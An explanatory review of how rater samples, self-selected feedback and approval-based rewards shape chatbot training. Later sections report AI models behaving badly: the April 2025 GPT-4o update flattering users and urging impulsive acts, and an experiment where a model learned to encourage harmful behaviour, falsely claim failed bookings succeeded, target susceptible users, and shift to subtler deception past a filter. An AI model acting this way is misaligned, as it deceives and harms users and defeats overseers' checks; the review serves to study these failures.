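The best-known early description of paid raters comes from OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper. The company used about 40 contractors, and 19 of them answered a voluntary demographic survey. Of those 19, roughly three-quarters were under 35 and nearly nine in ten had a degree. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi.

A year later, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared language models' answers to nearly 1,500 Pew survey questions with those of 60 groups of Americans. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, educated and well-off people. People over 65 were among the groups whose views the models matched worst. This fits a young and educated pool of raters, but the study did not vary who did the rating, so other parts of the training could have caused the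 lean. Most of the contractors who described themselves weren't American, which makes it harder to attribute the lean to their own politics.

In September 2025, Zhou and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of 500 American participants on Prolific had never used a chat model. The latest national figure at the time was that 66% of Americans had never used ChatGPT. The gap has narrowed since, but about half of American adults still said in February 2026 that they don't use chatbots. A developer that recruits on a site like Prolific to avoid its own users' bias will therefore mostly hire people who use other companies' models.

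The specialist vendors that supply the largest developers may have a different mix of raters.

### Paid raters and volunteers reward different answers

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compares seven preference datasets to find out what each one rewards. The method converts the text of both answers in a pair into lists of numbers and subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to describe each difference using about four of 32 possible features. A language model uses examples to name each feature, such as "uses emojis". A regression then estimates how much a feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant.

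The datasets differ most strikingly on refusals. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected from paid crowdworkers, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 percentage points. On Arena, refusing a request lowered it by 31 points, the largest effect the researchers found there. They read examples and confirmed that voters had often preferred unsafe content to a proper refusal. Avoiding sexual role-play also lowered an Arena answer's chance of winning by 14 points.

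A reward model trained on Arena's votes picked up this preference. On a safety test, it chose the right answer 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Reversing up to 1,000 of the votes most affected by the refusal feature raised its score to 46.2%, without measurable harm to its other abilities.

Movva and colleagues measured correlations, so their comparison can't separate the effect of the raters from the effects of their instructions, the prompts and the answers. It therefore doesn't show that paying people makes them more cautious. Anthropic asked its crowdworkers to judge whether answers were helpful and harmless, while Arena's visitors had no such instructions. An Arena voter has usually written the request too, so a vote against a refusal often comes from the person who was just refused. The datasets also contain different prompts, and their answers were generated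 by different methods.

The same difficulty affects milder disagreements. Flippant jokes help an answer on Arena and on Reddit, where forum users vote, but hurt it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helps on Arena but hurts in PRISM, whose designers encouraged raters to discuss contentious subjects. These differences may come from the subjects rather than the raters, since a joke that suits a question about hot dogs may not suit one about abortion.

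A dataset can suggest that its raters hold a value they don't. In the Community Alignment dataset, for example, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points, although 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The examples suggested that these answers lost because sustainability was irrelevant to what people had asked. A reward model could still learn to penalise it where it is relevant.

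### Which differences change the judgements

To tell whether ratings differ because of the raters or their surroundings, researchers have to show different people the same answers. Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025). Each person rated five answers from a shared set of 1,761 answers to gender-related prompts, scoring them on five qualities including toxicity and emotional awareness.

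Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a model of ordered ratings, so they most likely describe differences in the odds of giving a higher score rather than differences in the scores.

The researchers then trained separate copies of seven small and medium-sized models on different groups' ratings. Copies trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than copies trained on men's. Copies trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher for emotional awareness than copies trained on conservatives', and copies trained on White participants' ratings scored higher than those trained on Black participants' by a similar amount. This is the most direct evidence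 that the choice of raters affects what a model learns.

The effects are small, though, and another AI model did the scoring. Raters within each group also disagreed a good deal. Black participants had rated the original answers higher on emotional awareness, so their ratings did less to change the model. A lower score therefore doesn't mean that a group cares less about emotional awareness.

Age seems to matter more than politics or ethnicity for which chatbot people like. Petrova and colleagues, who work for Prolific, had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talk to two models at once and pick a winner. Across 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came second among Britons aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those 55 and over.

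Ranks can exaggerate differences, because many of the lower-placed models were almost tied and a slight change in votes could move them several places. The result also reflects taste more than values. When participants compared the models on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of the comparisons ended in a tie, probably because ordinary conversations seldom raised these topics. The participants came from Prolific, so those over 55 were probably far more used to chatbots than most people their age.

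Some preferences are similar across these groups. *HumT DumT* (2025) found that people generally preferred the answers in PRISM that sounded less human-like. Race, gender, age and familiarity with language models made no statistically significant difference to that preference, so an unrepresentative sample could still measure it accurately.

A group can be scarce among users without judging answers differently, or judge them differently without being scarce. The evidence on the two points often comes apart:

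| Characteristic | Difference in American chatbot use | Effect on judgements of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Large: 66% under 30, 23% at 65 and over | Changes which models people prefer, according to Petrova and colleagues |
| Income | Large: 41% lower, 66% upper | Not tested in either study |
| Education | Adopters more educated in the survey by Zhou and colleagues | Not tested in either study |
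| Sex | Small overall; men more often use chatbots daily | Changes toxicity ratings and, slightly, the trained model, according to Ali and colleagues |
| Party or politics | None by party | Changes ratings of emotional awareness and, slightly, the trained model |
| Race and ethnicity | Asian Americans well above other groups | Black and White participants' ratings differ, with a slight effect on the trained model |

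Republicans and Democrats use chatbots equally, but people on the left and right rate the same answers differently. A political skew is therefore more likely to come from which users vote on answers, or whom a company hires to rate them, than from who uses chatbots. Chatbot use differs widely by income, but no one has tested whether that gap matters. The largest untested difference is between users and non-users. Zhou and colleagues asked non-users which tasks mattered to them, but did not ask them to choose between two answers.

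## How does a skewed sample change what the system learns, and when can it be corrected?

Suppose a developer wants its chatbot to reflect the preferences of a town of 100 people. For a certain question, the 70 people over 50 all prefer a formal answer, X, and the 30 people under 50 all prefer a chatty one, Y. Only 20% of the older people use the chatbot, compared with 60% of the younger people, so the sample contains 14 people who prefer X and 18 who prefer Y. If each of them compares the two answers once, 56% of the recorded choices favour Y, although 70% of the town prefers X.

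### How training magnifies the skew

A reward model that fits these choices scores Y above X by ln(18/14), or about 0.25. If everyone in the town had taken part, it would have scored X above Y by ln(70/30), or about 0.85. The usage rates account for the whole difference:

ln(14/18) = ln(70/30) + ln(20%/60%), or −0.25 = 0.85 − 1.10

In general, selection shifts the gap between two answers' scores by the logarithm of the ratio of their supporters' chances of entering the data. In this town, the majority in the data flips to Y once people who prefer Y are more than 70/30 (about 2.3) times as likely to use the chatbot as people who prefer X. They are three times as likely, which is close to the ratio of chatbot use between Americans under 30 and those 65 and over.

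A gap of 0.25 is small, but reinforcement learning divides it by β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. If β is 0.1 and the reference policy gives X and Y equally often, the odds of Y become (18/14)^10, or about 12 to 1, and the trained model gives Y about 92.5% of the time. If the whole town had taken part, the model would have given X 99.98% of the time.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) show in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that when a model starts out equally likely to give each answer, training in effect raises each answer's share of raters to the power 1/β. Typical values of β are between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes the extreme case of no penalty (β = 0), where a 51% majority gets its answer every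 time.

When β is low, which side of 50% the sample falls on therefore matters more than the size of the sampling error. If a skew cut X's share from 70% to 55%, the model would still give X 88% of the time at a β of 0.1, whereas with the skew in the example it goes from giving X almost always to less than 8% of the time. The majority flips most easily on close questions. On a 52–48 split, it flips if supporters of the less popular answer are just 9% more likely to use the chatbot.

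Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty into two parts, so that a developer can control the variety of answers separately from how far the model moves from the reference policy. At one setting, the model gives each answer as often as raters prefer it. Trained on the skewed sample, it would give Y 56% of the time instead of 92.5%, which reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. In their experiments, the method worked best between that setting and ordinary training, because too much variety lowered the quality of the answers. Favouring the majority can also help when disagreement is just noise. Raters disagree 37% of the time in the HH-RLHF dataset they used, and much of this is probably random error.

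### Reweighting the groups

Post-stratification gives each group the weight it has in the target population. A rater's weight is the group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Older people make up 70% of the town but 44% of the sample, so each older rater counts as 1.6 people, and each younger rater counts as 0.53. The weighted totals are 22.4 for X and 9.6 for Y, which restores the town's 70%.

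In training, the developer can multiply each comparison's term in the loss by the rater's weight. The method in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) instead copies the ratings of under-represented people until the groups have roughly the right proportions.

Reweighting brings the reward model's estimate back to 70%, but it doesn't do the same for the chatbot's answers. With β at 0.1, the younger people still almost never get the answer they prefer. A developer who wants them to get it 30% of the time has to change the training objective as well as reweight the data.

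Inverse-probability weighting, a closely related method, divides each person's answer by their chance of being in the sample. Each older user then represents five people and each younger user one and two-thirds, which again gives 70 and 30.

Both methods become unreliable when a developer divides people by age, sex, education and region at once, because many combinations then contain only one or two raters. Pollsters often use multilevel regression and post-stratification instead. As *Post-stratified importance sampling* (2026) explains, they fit a model that predicts the answer from people's traits, then average its predictions, weighting each combination by its share of the population, usually taken from a census. For a combination with few raters, the model also uses data from similar combinations.

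These corrections require the developer to know the raters' traits, which many products and voting sites never record. They also reduce precision. Because 14 older people stand in for 70, the 32 weighted raters provide about as much information as 25 raters from a balanced sample would, by a standard formula from survey statistics. If no older people used the chatbot, weighting could not represent them. Reweighting by the wrong trait doesn't help either. If men and women in the town had the same preferences and used the chatbot equally, balancing the sample by sex would leave the false majority for Y in place.

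### When users differ from non-users of the same age

Now suppose that half of the older users prefer the chatty answer, perhaps because people who are comfortable with chatbots don't mind banter. The 56 older people who don't use the chatbot all still prefer the formal one. The true share for X is now 63%, made up of those 56 people and seven older users. The sample contains seven choices for X and 25 for Y.

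Reweighting treats the 14 older users as typical of all 70 older people, so it counts half of the 70 as preferring X. The resulting estimate of 35% is closer to the truth than the raw 22%, but it is still below 50%, while the true share is above 50%. With β at 0.1, the trained model gives Y 99.8% of the time.

The correction fails because it assumes that people with the same observed traits answer alike in the sample and in the target population, an assumption stated in *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2026). Nobody can check this from the sample. The 68 people who don't use the chatbot could hold any view, so the 32 recorded choices are consistent with a true share for X anywhere from 7% to 75%. Recording more traits can help, for example if confidence with technology explains both who uses the chatbot and who likes banter. But it can't help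 if the preference depends on chatbot use itself, because the sample contains no non-users.

Statisticians call such data "missing not at random" because the chance that an answer goes unrecorded depends on the answer itself, even among people with the same recorded traits. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) points to abundant evidence of this in samples that people choose to join. It also warns that researchers can't fully correct for some kinds of selection without stronger assumptions or knowledge of how people entered the sample.

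The effect is sometimes small. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) applies a correction for this problem to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. The correction changed the results substantially for a few attitude questions and negligibly for most. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary opinion surveys but less so about chatbots, because the main results assume that 65% of people don't respond, whereas well over 90% of chatbot answers get no rating.

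### Ratings that depend on satisfaction

Even if everyone in the town used the chatbot, few would rate its answers, and those who did might be unusually annoyed. Suppose 80% of answers satisfy users, and satisfied users leave a rating 1% of the time while dissatisfied users do so 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, the 800 that satisfy would get eight thumbs-up and the other 200 would get ten thumbs-down. Measured approval would be 8 out of 18, or 44%.

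Response rates this low are realistic. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 Google programmers using an internal coding assistant and found that they rated about 200 of 36,000 conversational turns, or 0.6%. Users of Asta, an AI tool for scientific research, rated fewer than 2% of reports, according to *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026). Ratings can also be skewed towards both extremes. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, consider the people who rate Claude's answers a self-selected group that probably over-represents very good and very bad conversations.

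Developers can get more data by interpreting behaviour, but this data is also skewed. Nam and colleagues used a language model to judge the mood of programmers' follow-up messages and found a signal in about 8% of turns. Negative messages outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. One likely reason is that programmers whose code still fails have to write again, while those whose code works can leave.

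Copying an answer is another possible sign of approval. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, point out that not copying an answer isn't a sign of disapproval. People copy useful facts into documents but seldom copy a pleasant conversation. The paper's method assumes that users copy an answer when they both like it and are inclined to act, and estimates the probability of each condition.

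Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting training objective is unbiased if those estimated probabilities are correct. That condition is hard to meet because the logs record only how often users both like an answer and copy it. A 4% copy rate could mean that 80% of users like the answer and 5% of those copy it, but it could equally mean that 8% like it and half of those copy it. The researchers tested the method on copying they simulated from datasets of explicit ratings, so the tests don't establish that it can separate liking from copying in a real product.

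A skew in ratings distorts measured approval more reliably than it distorts training. In the example, selection lowers the log-odds of approval by ln(5), or about 1.6. If it does so for every answer, a reward model that predicts approval will score them all 1.6 too low, and the ranking won't change. Skews harm training when they differ between answers.

Suppose a short answer satisfies 80% of people and a long one only 70%. Satisfied readers rate either answer 1% of the time. Dissatisfied readers rate the short answer 5% of the time but the long one only 2% of the time, because many give up before reaching the rating button. Positive ratings then make up 44% of the short answer's ratings and 54% of the long one's, so training would favour the answer that satisfies fewer people.

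### Why more clicks don't help

The problem in the thumbs example is arithmetical. The developer observes two quantities, eight thumbs-up and ten thumbs-down per 1,000 answers. Three unknown quantities produce them: the share of answers that satisfy, the rate at which satisfied users respond, and the rate at which dissatisfied users respond. Each row of this table leads to exactly the same clicks:

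| Answers that satisfy | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 5% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 2% |
| 44% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 20% | 4% | 1.25% |

A million more answers would make the estimates of the two observed rates more precise but would not help determine which row is correct. Using the plain average means assuming the third row, where satisfied and dissatisfied users respond equally often.

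In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tested how far prior knowledge can correct for skewed feedback. They took 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored four answers to each prompt. They counted a score of at least 7 out of 10 as satisfaction, which made the true approval rate 62%. They then sorted the prompts into 18 topics, discarding the nearly half that fitted none, and simulated users who rated more often when dissatisfied.

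In the main test, dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond, depending on the topic. The plain average of the ratings was 26%, or 36 points too low. Reweighting the topics to match their share of all conversations still left an error of about 25 points, because dissatisfied users were over-represented within each topic. For the same reason, reweighting by age in the town could not correct for a difference among older people.

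The researchers also tried several models that estimated response rates from the clicks with little or no prior information. These models' estimates were off by 22 to 33 points, and one was too high, at 85%. The successful model started from two rough assumptions, that satisfied users respond about 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to respond. It estimated 55%, which was off by eight points.

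| Largest possible ratio of dissatisfied to satisfied response rates | Error of the plain average | Error with prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 2.5 points | 12.5 points |
| 3 to 1 | 18 points | 4 points |
| 10 to 1 | 36 points | 8 points |
| 30 to 1 | 43 points | 13 points |

The paper's abstract reports errors of 25 to 43 points for the plain average, but the detailed results include errors as low as 2.5 points. The difference matters because correcting for a skew that doesn't exist introduces one. When satisfied and dissatisfied users responded equally often, the correction made the estimate worse.

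The test also favored the successful model, because the simulator drew satisfied users' response rates evenly from 2% to 12%, making the assumed 7% exactly the average. The model's 95% interval still ran from 38% to 72%. The interval contained the true value in all 50 repetitions of the main test, but it is too wide to distinguish a mediocre chatbot from a fairly good one.

A model that assumed equal response rates within each topic gave much narrower intervals, which missed the truth all 50 times. Yet it predicted the observed clicks almost as well as the successful model. A close fit to the feedback is therefore no evidence that a correction works. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend testing corrections on data where the truth is known.

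### Finding out who stays silent

To apply the correction, an operator needs the two response rates. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest estimating them from the numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down on a product's dashboard. This requires guessing what fraction of answers satisfy users, and they suggest one half. They argue that this isn't circular, because the range they allow around the resulting rates is wide enough to cover any plausible level of satisfaction.

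That defence is weak. In the thumbs example, guessing one half means using the second row of the table, with response rates of 1.6% and 2%. Correcting the clicks with those rates gives an estimate of 50%, the original guess. The shortcut did little harm in the simulation because the true figure, 62%, was close to one half, but it would mislead if 80% of answers were satisfactory.

The missing information has to come from somewhere other than voluntary clicks. The most direct source is what Morandi and Viswanathan call an anchor set, a small collection of conversations whose quality people have judged. If a developer picks 200 answers at random and gets nearly everyone who received them to judge them, the result will usually fall within six points of the true 80%, while an estimate from a million voluntary clicks will be very close to 44%.

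If most people still ignore the request, the developer can vary how it asks. For example, a random half of users might see a prominent request, which raises the response rate to 10% among satisfied users and 20% among dissatisfied ones. Measured approval in that half is 67%, compared with 44% in the other half. Because users were assigned at random, the higher figure is evidence that people who need more prompting are more satisfied. The developer still has to assume something about the 88% who ignored the prominent request.

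This works only if the request changes who responds. *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (2025) examines an American survey on voting that randomly varied its title, its questionnaire, an advance postcard and the visibility of a cash incentive. None of these clearly affected who responded, so the researchers instead corrected the turnout estimate with callback data, which record how many attempts each reply took. A chatbot's operator could similarly compare people who rate an answer at once with people who do so only after a reminder.

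### When people judge only their own questions

Weighting can correct how much each group counts, but it can't supply judgements that nobody made. Suppose that the older people in the town ask the chatbot only about medicines and prefer the formal answer, while the younger people ask only about computer code and prefer the chatty one. A developer can't tell whether the difference comes from the people or the subject, and giving the older people more weight adds no information about how they would like code explained.

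A user's aims influence both the prompts they write and the answers they prefer, so a reward model can mistake an effect of the user's aims for an effect of the prompt. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) calls this confounding. In the paper's example, medical experts ask about niche topics and also like detailed answers full of jargon. A model trained on their ratings may learn that difficult medical questions call for jargon, and then use jargon when a frightened patient asks such a question.

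A system can learn what each kind of user wants from each kind of answer only if every combination of user and answer has some chance of appearing in the data, a condition called overlap. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens as overlap disappears. They used a version of HH-RLHF in which every pair of answers has two labels, one for which answer is more helpful and one for which answer is less harmful. Some of these labels are synthetic. The original raters had judged helpfulness mostly on ordinary requests and harmlessness on provocative ones.

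The researchers trained reward models on 30,000 comparisons each and told each model the rater's aim. They varied how often the aim matched the type of prompt, from 50% of the time (when the two were unrelated) to 100%. They then tested the models on mismatched cases, such as a rater who cares about helpfulness judging a provocative request.

When aim and prompt type were unrelated in the training data, the simplest design was 60% accurate on mismatched cases and 61% accurate on matched ones. When they always matched, accuracy fell to 55% on mismatched cases, where guessing would give 50%, and rose to 64% on matched ones. A developer who tested the model only on data like its training data would have seen an improvement.

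When aim and prompt type matched 80% of the time, a design that discouraged the model from using clues about prompt type scored 61% on mismatched cases, compared with 57% for the simplest design. When aim and prompt type always matched, its score fell to about 54%, no better than the other designs. Training of this kind can make good use of a few mismatched examples, but it still needs them. Real developers also face a harder task, because they don't usually know what each user is trying to achieve.

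Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore recommend changing how developers collect the data. Ideally, developers would assign prompts and answers at random to a representative group of people, but they can also ask users for their reasons or deliberately seek out rare combinations. Random assignment would work better for learning what the public finds acceptable than for learning whether an answer solved someone's problem, which a stranger often can't judge.

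### When people misjudge their own experience

A complete and balanced sample can still mislead if people's choices don't reflect what is good for them. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) asked in *From Observation to Intervention* whether an AI system could detect this mismatch from behaviour. They use "bias" to mean a distortion in one person's thinking, not a skew in the sample.

In one model, a user repeatedly chooses between options, sees whether each choice worked, and gradually favours whatever seems to work best. Suppose a student tries different ways of revising for tests. One method works half the time, but the student mistakes 40% of its failures for successes, so it seems to work 70% of the time. An AI system that sees only which method the student picks can't distinguish this student from one who judges the results correctly and whose method does work 70% of the time.

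Biechy and colleagues prove that when the distortion is constant, the two users' choices follow identical probabilities, however long the system observes them. In their simulations, standard classifiers identified the correct user 50% of the time. As in the thumbs example, different combinations of hidden causes lead to the same observations.

Confirmation bias is easier to expose because the surer people are that an option works, the more of its failures they explain away. If the system makes a favoured option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user soon abandons it, while a biased user carries on. In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row were enough to tell the two types of user apart with high reliability. A gentler version, which interfered only when users picked the option themselves, took 27 rounds.

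The test can't detect a user who overlooks a constant share of successes but always recognises failure, because forced failures look the same to that user as to anyone else. Nobody has yet shown whether passive observation could reveal confirmation bias. The researchers did not test their method on people.

It would also be hard to justify outside a laboratory. Biechy and colleagues say that systems should never fabricate outcomes, and that 16 failures in a row would drive real users away. They suggest low-stakes studies in which users give consent and can check the evidence themselves.

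A system that sees outcomes as well as choices doesn't need to stage failures. In the simulations, an observer that saw both could gradually tell biased users from unbiased ones. For computer code, a developer can often observe the outcome by running the program. But if someone asks whether to forgive a brother, there may be no outcome to check.

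## What happens when users' approval becomes the reward?

When approval is the reward, an answer that people overrate earns more reward than it deserves, so training makes answers of that kind more common. OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o shows how a company's tests can miss this effect.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. It combined several changes, including fresher data, a different use of memory, and the new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. By OpenAI's account, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Willison (2025) highlighted a Reddit user's report that ChatGPT had called a plan to sell "shit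 on a stick" genius and recommended investing $30,000 in it.

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the GPT-4o update generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it. The company released the update because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

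OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and usage, so this test measured much the same thing as the new reward. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its advice has improved. The testers' unease didn't depend on users' approval, so it could point to a problem even when the test results were good.

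By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good, to give hands-on testing more weight, to add tests for sycophancy, and to announce even subtle updates. It also planned trials with users who volunteer to give feedback, although volunteers are another self-selected group. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Willison quotes the company as saying that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

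OpenAI did not establish how much the thumbs signal contributed. Its "early assessment" was that the combined changes "may have played a part", and its account does not compare versions trained with and without the signal. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. The episode is good evidence that a sycophantic model can win users' approval in testing, but weaker evidence that training on the thumbs signal made the model sycophantic.

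The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* describes a later New York Times investigation into OpenAI's efforts to increase use of ChatGPT. The newspaper found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases concern ChatGPT in general, so they don't show how much harm came from an update that lasted a few days.

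### Sycophancy in 2026

*AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* ("What is AI sycophancy?"; Lee, 2026) summarises experiments that Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford published in *Science* in March. They gave 11 models real requests for advice about personal situations. Human respondents endorsed what the person had done 39% of the time, and the models did so about 49 percentage points more often. In about 2,000 Reddit disputes where most commenters had blamed the writer, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

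The researchers also ran experiments with 2,405 people, who became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make up after one conversation with a sycophantic model. They also trusted that model more and were more willing to use it again. A developer that rewarded trust and repeat use would therefore have rewarded the advice that made people less willing to repair their relationships.

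In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared the ordinary behaviour of a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, with its behaviour when instructed to put accuracy above agreement, to flatter gently, or to flatter strongly. When a simulated user kept disputing its answers to factual questions, the model was right 82% of the time with the accuracy instruction, 60% with its ordinary behaviour and 9% with the strong flattery instruction.

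About 400 people then used one of the four versions, either to discuss policy questions or to get feedback on emails. They found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, although it had instructions to stay respectful. The quality of the finished emails didn't differ detectably. People also didn't rate the flattering versions above the ordinary one, so candour lowered approval more clearly than extra flattery raised it. But with about 50 people per version in each study, the researchers could have missed modest differences.

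It is less clear whether training on people's preferences causes sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a 2023 finding by Anthropic that models trained to predict human preferences often favoured convincingly written sycophantic answers over accurate ones. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined the preferences themselves. They objected that earlier work often counted all agreement as sycophancy, even though an answer should agree with a user who says something true. They used an AI grader to assess both the user's claim and how far each answer validated it. The grader matched the majority of human judges on 92% of a set of examples.

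On Arena, raters preferred the more validating answer in 28% of comparisons and the less validating one in 20%. In the rest, the two answers were equally validating. This 8-point advantage for validation was slightly larger in HH-RLHF and almost absent in Community Alignment, and it was often largest where the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, validation had a 23-point advantage on Arena, compared with 3 points in HH-RLHF and a 2-point disadvantage in Community Alignment. As in the comparison by Movva and colleagues, these differences between datasets could be due to instructions and prompts as well as raters.

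Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference weak, but a low β would magnify it. The more validating answer won 59% of the Arena comparisons that didn't end in a tie. If two answers differed in nothing else and the reference policy gave them equally often, that 59% preference would lead the optimal policy to choose the more validating one about 97% of the time at a β of 0.1. Real answers differ in many other ways, which can weaken the effect.

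In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) looked for this magnification in three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They ran three sycophancy tests on every copy. After the models had learned to imitate good answers, but before preference training, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. One of the largest increases came after preference training, during a stage that rewards answers a program can check. In that stage, OLMo 3's rate of agreement with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94%.

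This makes it hard to attribute most of the sycophancy in those models to human preferences. It doesn't settle what happened to GPT-4o, because the open models learned from fixed sets of comparisons, not from live users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The finding means that leaving users' approval out of the reward won't by itself produce a candid model.

Even without further training, a model's memory of a user can add to the sycophancy that training has already introduced. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models.

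### Targeting the people who approve

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how far beyond sycophancy a model would go to win approval if approval were its only reward. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users. In each round, the model held conversations and the simulated users judged them. The researchers then trained the model on the best-liked and least-liked conversations, using Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, before starting the next round.

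There were four kinds of conversation:

- **Therapy:** users described a temptation, such as drugs or violence, and approved of encouragement. The model learned to encourage them and sometimes to advise them how to go about it.
- **Booking:** users asked for a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to talk users out of the trip.
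- **Advice:** users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave better ratings later if they tried it and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- **Politics:** users revealed their opinions in their questions. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion.

These habits appeared within a few rounds. The researchers then made the therapy users more realistic by having only some of them approve of harmful encouragement. The profiles of these susceptible users suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the other profiles suggested independence. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement and everyone else sound advice. It did so even when the profiles didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible, because it could use any consistent difference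 to tell the two groups apart.

The formula for the optimal policy helps explain why 2% of users is enough. It applies to each prompt separately, regardless of how common the prompt is. If susceptible users wrote exactly like everyone else, the approval of the other 98% would outweigh theirs. But when their messages set them apart, the best-rewarded answer to those messages depends only on their own approval. Their rarity just means that training has fewer examples to learn from. Training can therefore tailor answers to this minority, including answers that harm them.

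Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in examples from standard safety datasets barely reduced the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task the model switched from lying about bookings to a subtler deception, asking users whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. In the therapy and politics tasks, the filter recognised most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that the filter let through.

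Published tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Adding safety data made models score better on these tests without making them much safer in therapy conversations. The tests use general prompts, which may contain no sign that a user is susceptible. To detect the change, a developer would have to examine conversations like those used in training, which outsiders usually can't obtain.

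The experiment used no real users. The researchers call the advice task unrealistic because it assumes that people enjoy the harmful choice. They found similar results with Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but all the models tested are small and old by current standards. The work supports the claim that if some people approve of harmful answers and their messages reveal this, training on approval can teach a model to exploit them. The Stanford experiments make the first condition plausible for one-sided advice, but not for encouragement to take heroin.

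Williams and colleagues cite related evidence from real people. In a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, training on human feedback made models better at persuading human judges that wrong answers were right. Paid raters should be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer.

A later experiment found a much smaller effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on scores from an AI judge whose criteria emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony, chosen because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately 3 percentage points more often than a model whose judge played the same values down. Randomly chosen values sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it. The earlier effects were probably larger because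 the simulated therapy users had openly approved of harm, so the reward favoured it.

### When a learner can choose its own goal

A booking assistant that talks someone out of a trip changes what that person wants, then earns approval for satisfying the new preference. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses the general case, in which a system learns its goal from people while already acting on it. In its example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Becoming a banker is easier than becoming a doctor, so a child who wants to be a banker will score 10 and a child who wants to be a doctor will score 1.

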